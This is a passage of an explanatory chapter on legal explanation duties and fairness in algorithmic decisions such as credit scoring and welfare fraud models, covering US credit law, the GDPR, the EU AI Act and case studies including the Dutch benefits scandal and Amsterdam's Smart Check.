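
### Refusal notices in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and religion, and requires them to give specific reasons when they take "adverse action", such as refusing a loan. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets out the details in Regulation B. Ana's bank must notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving her complete application. It can include its reasons in the notice or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them.

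Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that Ana fell short of the qualifying score or did not meet the bank's internal standards. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, explains what counts as a specific reason:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason. There is no fixed number, but more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
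- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the residence was too short.
- The lender must name the real factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The commentary's example is the age of a car.

The condition about unclear connections covers nonintuitive rules. A bank that refused Ana because of her phone's battery level would have to disclose that reason, but would not have to explain why battery level predicts repayment.

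Under the commentary, the bank may choose the principal reasons in more than one way. It may compare Ana's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose all applicants again average an income of 35,000, 20 months at their address and half a missed payment. Those who only just passed average 28,000, 30 months and half a missed payment, which gives them 61 points.

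| Factor | Ana's points | Average of all applicants | Ana's difference | Average of those who just passed | Ana's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 70 | −10 | 56 | +4 |
| Months at address | 12 | 10 | +2 | 15 | −3 |
| Missed payments | −20 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The bank could lawfully compare Ana either with all applicants or with those who just passed. In the first comparison, she lost points on her income and her missed payment. In the second, the missed payment is the main reason, her time at her address is a much smaller one, and her income is not a reason.

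The comparison with all applicants gives the same figures as SHAP, because the two calculations are identical for a weighted sum. A neural network's score is not a sum of separate points for each factor, so a lender that uses one needs another method. The commentary allows any method that gives results substantially similar to those of the two comparisons. But explanation methods often give different results for the same network, and it isn't obvious how anyone would show that one of them meets this test.

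The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters. If the bank followed the sample for credit scoring and compared Ana with all applicants, her notice might read:

> Dear Ana, thank you for applying for a loan. We are sorry that we cannot offer you one. We used a scoring system that awards points for facts about each applicant, based on how past customers repaid their loans, and you did not score enough points. The main reasons you scored lower than other applicants were your income and missed payments to other lenders. We took the record of missed payments from a report by [name and address of the credit reporting agency]. The agency had no part in our decision and cannot explain it. You can get a free copy of the report if you ask the agency within 60 days, and you can dispute anything in it that is wrong.

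The bank would add its contact details and a standard notice about discrimination. Another sample form has a checklist of reasons, including "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Ana's bank could not tick that box, because its formula ignores the amount she asked for. The CFPB does not let lenders choose the closest reason on the list if it isn't the one they used.

This notice would let Ana discover that the missed payment belongs to another customer. The duty to give reasons does not entitle her to know the weights or the threshold, or that another 4,000 of income would have been enough.

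### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

In May 2022, the CFPB (2022) announced that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if they rely on complex algorithms. According to Cooley's summary of the accompanying circular, *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a lender may break the law by using a model so complex that the lender cannot say why it refused someone. The CFPB's later *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) dealt with how lenders with AI or complex models use the sample checklists.

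The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed the two as withdrawn in April 2026. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's position was that it should reissue even lawful guidance only where necessary to reduce compliance burdens.

The withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or the commentary. A lender that can't identify the factors behind a refusal still can't describe them accurately. But lenders no longer have an explicit warning that complexity is no excuse. Morgan Lewis reports that the bureau has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025, so lenders may also have less reason to fear enforcement.

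Lenders that use language models could find the accuracy requirement especially hard to meet. A model's written reasons might omit a factor that changed the outcome. If a bank copied those reasons into its letter to the applicant, the letter would not list the factors actually considered, and the bank might not know.

### Whether Europeans have a right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data in general. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention,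 express their view and contest the decision.

Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask whether an organisation makes automated decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71. Recitals set out the purposes of an EU law but are not legally binding by themselves.

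Scholars therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that it did. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that the binding articles required organisations to give only general information about how a system works, which they could provide before making any decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. On the narrower view, Ana's bank could tell her only that it considers income, time at an address and missed payments.

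#### SCHUFA

It was also unclear who had to explain a decision when one company calculated the score and another acted on it. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. If so, the bank would have had to explain the decision to her, but only SCHUFA had the information needed to do so.

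In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). If Ana's bank bought its scores and almost always followed them, the supplier would therefore owe her an explanation, even if a bank employee signed the letter. The ruling leaves room for argument about how much influence counts as strong.

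#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The CJEU addressed the dispute over explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, despite the refusal.

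An Austrian court had already ruled that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and CK sued. An expert told the next court that CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer. With the formula and values, she might have been able to recalculate her score.

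The CJEU ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. However complex the system is, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, is not concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

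The ruling largely settles the scholars' dispute in favour of a right to an explanation that people can understand, but not to full disclosure. Ana's bank could probably comply by telling her which three facts it used and that an income of 34,000 would have changed its decision. It is less clear what a bank that uses a neural network should say. A counterfactual could be correct without revealing any principles the network applied, and the bank's own experts might not know them.

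Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would reveal such a secret. The court held that such a general exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. Cofone and Strandburg defend similar arrangements, arguing that applicants, competitors and the general public use disclosures for different purposes.

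### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers the design of AI systems as well as their use. Its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them, called *deployers*, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must provide instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known limitations. Article 11 also requires them to prepare technical documentation, including the reasons for their main design choices. This documentation resembles the records that Selbst and Barocas recommend. Authorities can inspect it, but Ana has no right to see it.

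Article 86 of the AI Act lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions that an employee makes on the basis of a system's output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling it matters mainly for decisions that are not fully automated. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

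In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the application of Articles 11 and 13 to credit scoring and most other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were missing. The European Parliament's online guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

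The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is outside the postponed part of the Act, so it should apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes. A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

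The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A bank that installs a neural network in 2027 and does not change its design could keep using it without meeting Article 13. The Act also excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it would not cover Ana's formula if an analyst chose the weights by hand.

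### State laws in the United States

California's privacy regulator has issued regulations on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. A business that uses such technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans, must notify people beforehand and usually let them opt out. On request, it must explain the system's logic and how it used the output in that person's case, though it may withhold trade secrets.

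These rules do not apply to a business if an employee who knows how to interpret the output reviews it and has the authority to change the decision. California's privacy statute also exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, so the regulations would probably not help Ana with a bank loan, but they could help a rejected tenant or job applicant.

Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, gives people more information about individual decisions. When a company profiles someone to make a significant decision, that person can ask for the reason and, where feasible, what they could have done to get a different result and could do in future. They can also review the data and, if the data were wrong, have the company reconsider the decision. If the law did not exempt banks, Ana could use these rights to learn about the 34,000 and have the other customer's missed payment removed.

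Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers that use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion to notify workers and applicants. A rejected applicant learns from this notice that a system exists, but not which facts it used.

### Three court cases about systems people could not check

#### Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting, but he denied taking part. The judge, who had seen COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because the company that produced COMPAS kept secret how it calculated them.

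In 2016, the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court forbade judges to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required warnings about the tool's limitations. This was a case of secrecy, because Loomis knew much of what went into the scores but not the weights, like an applicant who has checked her three facts but cannot see that the bank deducts 20 points for a missed payment.

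#### The Houston teachers

Houston's school district rated teachers using scores that the software company SAS calculated from their students' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept its equations and code secret, so teachers could not reproduce their scores or check them for mistakes. The district also declined to correct errors promptly, because changing one teacher's score would change other teachers' scores.

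In 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim that this denied them due process to go to trial. The judge accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but said that if a public employer could not offer a fair procedure while using a secret algorithm, the remedy was to give up the policy. The district settled later that year, so the court did not reach a final judgment.

The problem that mattered was that the teachers could not verify their scores, mainly because of secrecy. Publication might not have been enough to fix this, since each score depended on data about many other teachers' students. By contrast, Ana needs only three facts about herself to check her 52.

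#### SyRI

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined personal data from many public agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods and did not automatically notify the people it flagged. They also refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would then change their behaviour to avoid detection.

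In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. The government said SyRI did not use self-learning methods, but it kept the model secret, so the judges could not check this claim or determine whether the system was also inscrutable.

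In all three cases the rule was secret, and no court had to decide whether the people affected could have understood it if it had been published. The outcomes differed largely because of how the authorities used the results and what people could check. Loomis knew that the judge had his scores and could examine most of the inputs, while a Dutch resident might never learn that a risk report existed. The legal tests also differed, so the Dutch ruling does not show that Wisconsin's court misapplied American law.

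### Whether any of these laws demands an interpretable model

US credit law, the GDPR and the EU AI Act do not expressly require a model to be interpretable. US credit law requires lenders to give accurate reasons but lets them choose how to identify those reasons. The GDPR requires an intelligible explanation, which an organisation could in principle give for an opaque model. Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest, because it applies to the design of the system. But it requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's *output*, and a neural network with clear instructions and a good explanation tool might meet that standard.

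Using an interpretable model is not always enough to comply either. A lender whose model is a weighted sum of 5,000 features could send an applicant the entire formula and still breach the GDPR. Even Ana's short formula would probably need a brief explanation, since some applicants would not know how to use it.

The laws give lenders a reason to prefer simple models. Ana's bank can calculate its reasons directly from the card and be certain they are correct. A bank that explains a network with LIME or SHAP risks a court finding the explanation inaccurate. US lenders must disclose the factors "actually considered or scored", and European organisations must describe the principles "actually applied". If courts read these words strictly, Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations can misrepresent the original model could become a legal argument against using opaque models at all. The Court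 of Justice has not yet decided whether an approximation is good enough.

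## Do opacity and interpretability make decisions more or less equitable?

A bank can give every refused applicant accurate reasons and still turn down good borrowers from one group more often than those from another. People who call for open or interpretable models often hope to prevent this. They make three claims, which need different evidence:

- Opacity hides unfairness from people who could object to it.
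- Interpretability helps people find unfairness.
- Interpretability prevents unfairness.

Equity means that a system distributes its benefits, burdens and errors fairly among groups. It can be measured in several ways, and the same system can look unfair to one group by one measure and to a different group by another.

### Proxies

A *proxy* is a feature that correlates with something else, often a legally protected characteristic. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the example of a postcode, which may correlate with nationality or ethnicity. Ana's formula doesn't include country of birth, but it adds half a point for each month at the current address. Recent immigrants have usually spent less time at theirs, so they may miss out on loans. The card doesn't show who moves often, so a reader has to know this from elsewhere to recognise the proxy.

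Rules that people write by hand can have the same effect. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone who has been unemployed for more than six months. The rule is easy to understand, but it may exclude women who took maternity leave.

Removing a protected characteristic from the data leaves its proxies in place. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that when several features are correlated, training keeps whichever ones predict best. A model trained without race may therefore rely on an applicant's neighbourhood or high school.

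An examiner can measure the effect of a proxy without opening the model. Suppose Ana's bank lends to everyone who applies in a certain month, whatever their score, and later looks up the scores of those who repaid:

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 400 | 100 |
| Number of these who had scored below 60 | 40 | 25 |
| Share of good borrowers the bank would normally refuse | 10% | 25% |

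The examiner needs only each borrower's score, group and repayment record, and could fill in the same table for a secret scorecard or a neural network. ProPublica's journalists tested COMPAS in much this way, and Cofone and Strandburg would treat a gap between groups as a reason to demand further disclosure. Data on borrowers' groups may be the hardest to get, because US credit law generally forbids lenders from asking applicants their race, with exceptions such as home loans.

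The table does not show what causes the gap. To find out, the examiner could give everyone the same 12 points for time at their address and count the refusals again. If only 12 of the 100 good borrowers born abroad then scored below 60, that feature would account for 13 of the 25 refusals. With a network, the examiner would have to rerun the model on altered records, which requires access to it but no understanding of how it works.

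### Hidden criteria in the Dutch benefits scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities introduced a model that scored childcare benefit claims by their risk of being incorrect or fraudulent. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), and non-citizens received higher risk scores. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

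Amnesty International calls the model a black box because people could not see its inputs or calculations. For years, accused parents got no answer when they asked what they had done wrong. Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families* describes a couple the authorities summoned in 2014 to prove they had spent the benefit on childcare. After they supplied the details, the tax office asked for more documents without saying which, then stopped the benefit and demanded thousands of euros back for each of several years. According to Eychenne, even the staff who handled the flagged files did not understand the model's criteria.

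This is good evidence that opacity can hide unfairness. A published list of inputs would have exposed the question about citizenship, however complicated the rest of the model was, and parents could have objected to it without technical skill.

The harm also had causes other than secrecy. Officials had chosen to include citizenship, and Amnesty International reports that the tax authorities had an incentive to recover as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were true, to prove that the system was efficient. Officials can also read an objectionable rule and use it anyway. Amsterdam and Leiden once assessed welfare applicants with a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood as risk factors, and officials with access to it could presumably see that gender was included.

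### How an audit found the wrong target

American health systems use commercial programs to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They apply such programs to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one widely used program's risk scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

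The researchers could trace the cause because they had the program's data and knew that its makers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care. On average, Black patients in the sample had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care, which leads to less spending on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Even a program that predicted costs perfectly would have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

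Correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined costs with illness. This reduced the bias by 86% according to the business school Chicago Booth, or by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

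The study is better evidence for auditing than for interpretability, since nobody had to follow the program's calculations. If the program had been a short points card, doctors might have read that earlier hospital stays raise a patient's score and found this sensible. One line of documentation naming the target would have helped them more. Obermeyer and colleagues also stress that outsiders can often document a disparity but can only guess at its cause without the training data, the target and the method.

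### Whether algorithms are easier to check than people

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. A manager who hires few women may lie about the reasons or not know them, and one eye-tracking study found that recruiters look at a résumé for an average of six seconds. Asking the manager to decide again as if the applicant were a man won't produce a reliable answer. Statistics may not settle the matter either. If a firm has hired 10 people in five years and 20 qualifications might be relevant, there are too few cases to tell whether it treated equally qualified people alike.

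Kleinberg and colleagues call the learning procedure the *trainer* and the trained model the *screener*. People choose the outcome to predict, the features to offer the trainer, and the training data and procedure. The screener follows mechanically from those choices, so any gap between groups must come from the choices or from existing differences between the groups.

Suppose Ana's bank accepts 70% of applicants born in the country and 55% of those born abroad, a gap of 15 percentage points. An auditor with the bank's records could investigate it like this:

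1. The auditor retrains the model to predict repayment instead of profit, and the gap shrinks to 11 points.
2. The auditor adds records of rent payments, which help applicants with no history of borrowing, and the gap shrinks to 6.
3. The auditor tries a better training procedure, and the gap stays at 6.

The bank's choice of target then accounts for 4 points and its choice of features for 5. The remaining 6 may reflect differences in the applicants' circumstances, such as lower wages. Whether the bank has to correct for those differences is a legal and moral question, which it can't settle by retraining the model.

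People can test an algorithm for discrimination without reading the model itself. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that algorithms are opaque in the sense that people cannot tell from the code what one will do and have to run it to find out. Karvonen and Marks's study of hiring by language models did this by changing the names on résumés and comparing the results.

Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that hiding group membership from a model can make it less fair. If teachers write weaker recommendations for Black students than their work deserves, a college's model can learn to correct for this only if it has information about race.

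The argument depends on access and good records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to store their training data and other components for inspection, and warn that discrimination could otherwise become harder to detect than it is now. Systems that retrain constantly may leave no fixed version to examine. The records can also contain biases. In one of their examples, a manager who feels threatened by competent women hires only those female applicants who interview badly. The firm's data would make women look less productive than they are, and an auditor who retrained the model on the same data would reproduce the error.

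### Why a simpler rule can be less fair

Designers often make a model interpretable by using fewer features. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that, under certain assumptions, this makes the model both less accurate and less equitable.

Suppose 200 people apply for loans, half from an advantaged group A and half from a disadvantaged group D. Their chance of repaying depends only on their income and payment record.

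| Income | Payment record | Chance of repaying | Applicants from A | Applicants from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Clean | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| High | Missed payment | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Low | Clean | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| Low | Missed payment | 20% | 10 | 40 |

The bank ignores payment records to keep its rule simple. It gives all 100 people with high incomes the same score, their average of 75%, and chooses among them at random. If it can afford 10 loans, it can expect 7.5 of the borrowers to repay and 3 to be from group D.

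A more complicated rule does better. The bank first lends to the 10 members of group D who have high incomes and clean records, and then chooses at random among everyone else with a high income.

| Number of loans | Repaid, simple rule | Repaid, complicated rule | Loans to D, simple rule | Loans to D, complicated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 38.3 | 15 | 18.9 |
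| 100 | 75 | 75 | 30 | 30 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan measure efficiency by the average value of the people selected, which in this example is their chance of repaying, and equity by the share who come from group D. The complicated rule is never worse than the simple one on either measure, and is better on both if the bank makes fewer than 100 loans. They prove that a complicated rule with these advantages exists for every simple rule of this type.

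They also prove that simplifying a rule creates a reason to discriminate. Among people with high incomes, members of group A have a 77% chance of repaying on average, compared with 70% for group D, because fewer members of D have clean payment records. A bank that ignored these records and cared only about repayment would therefore gain by preferring group A. If it used the records, it would gain nothing from that preference, because anyone with a high income and a clean record has a 90% chance of repaying, whatever their group.

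Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr. After some places barred employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, racial gaps in callback rates grew. Employers may have used race as a substitute for the missing information.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Group membership has no effect on a person's true value once all the features are known.
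- Group D is at a disadvantage at every level. In the example, the ratio of A to D falls from 4 in the top row to 1.5, 0.67 and 0.25. If only the groups' averages differ, the result can fail, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a simple rule that nobody can improve in both respects.
- Simplifying means putting people who share certain features together and giving them all their true average. Short decision trees do this, but weighted sums such as Ana's formula do not. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether a similar result holds for weighted sums.
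- No two averages are equal by coincidence.

The complicated rule in the example also treats people differently according to their group. If the bank considered payment records but not group membership, it would choose its 10 borrowers from the 50 people in the top row and could expect 9 to repay. This rule would be more complex and more accurate than the simple one, but group D would get only 2 of the loans, one fewer than under the simple rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the groups may differ in something a decision-maker can lawfully consider, such as whether people live in a deprived area. Where the law forbids using group membership, as it does for race in US lending, the theorem gives little reason to expect a more complex model to be fairer.

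### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam designed a welfare model, Smart Check, to be interpretable and fair. It was meant to pick out applications that needed investigation, a job caseworkers did. The city used an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of additive model, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model's 15 features included an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, and gave journalists the code and several versions of the model.

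The city first tested the model on earlier applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
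| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports explains that when the true rate of problems differs between groups, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

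To reduce the bias, data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities whose applications had needed investigation, and more to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

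In 2023, the city tried the revised model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The original model had the opposite biases. The revised model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on consultants.

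Smart Check is strong evidence against the claim that interpretability prevents unfairness. The model's features had looked harmless enough to pass several reviews, and the city found the bias by counting errors. Lighthouse Reports could explain why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients, so the threshold was probably too low. But Lighthouse Reports could not readily explain why the bias had changed direction. Some of the change may have been chance, because there were so few applications.

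Reading a model's features can still reveal problems in a less careful design. Rotterdam used a welfare model that disproportionately flagged migrant mothers, and the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test for such bias. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified the bias beforehand by examining the model's categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy.

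Amsterdam's openness also had practical benefits. The city discovered the new bias during a short pilot, whereas the childcare benefits model was in use for years. But published information can be out of date. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the system as out of use, yet it omits the pilot's results and still states that the system treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

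After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city's own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, but it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' argument, because the city measured the model's bias and tried to correct it, but made no systematic attempt to correct its caseworkers' bias.

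### Who benefits from explanations

If a model is too complex to understand, applicants may depend on post-hoc explanations, which can be more accurate for some groups than for others. For example, a scorecard that imitates a network with 94% fidelity might agree with it on 78 of the 80 applicants from one group (97.5%) but only 16 of the 20 from another (80%). The overall figure would not show this difference.

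In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested four explanation methods on two types of black-box model, using data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. The explanations' fidelity, or how closely they matched the model's predictions, differed significantly between groups. Changing how the explanations were trained reduced the gaps in some settings, but no single solution worked in all of them, so the researchers recommend telling users about any gap that remains.

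Even an accurate explanation helps some people more than others. If Ana learns that she needs another 4,000 of income, she may be able to work extra hours, while someone with the same score who cares for a sick parent may not. Someone with a lower score of 40 would need another 10,000. If refused applicants from a disadvantaged group typically have lower scores, they will have more to do after receiving the same kind of explanation.

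People also need time, skill and official cooperation to challenge a system, and few welfare applicants could investigate one alone. The journalists who examined Smart Check spent eight months on it, and had to ask the city to run many of their tests because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. In other investigations, they had fought for over a year to get similar material.

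Organised groups can achieve more, but they do not always get what they ask for. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age, but the city went ahead with the pilot even though the council had called for the experiment to end. These cases show that disclosure can be hard to use, but they do not measure how much more it helps some groups than others.

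### The same people refused everywhere

Some unfairness doesn't follow the boundaries of any recognised group. Suppose a lender refuses people with low phone batteries for no good reason. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Creel and the philosopher Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision like this is not usually a special moral concern by itself. It becomes one when many organisations use the same algorithm, or algorithms based on the same data, because a person may then be shut out of many opportunities.

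If ten lenders each wrongly refused 10% of good borrowers, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all ten would refuse a particular good borrower would be one in ten billion. If all ten bought the same model, it would be one in ten. Each lender would be as accurate as before, but a good borrower whom the model refused could no longer get a loan by applying to another lender.

Creel and Hellman suggest introducing randomness into algorithmic decisions so that they do not exclude the same people every time. Lenders could, for example, choose at random among several equally accurate models. Random selection could be compatible with Kroll and colleagues' procedural regularity, provided no interested party controls it.

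Making the model interpretable would not solve this problem, because the battery rule would still exclude the same people from every bank that used it, even if everyone understood it. Comparing error rates by sex or ethnicity might not reveal the pattern, because the people affected might have nothing in common except their phone batteries. To find it, a regulator would have to compare different lenders' decisions about the same applicants.
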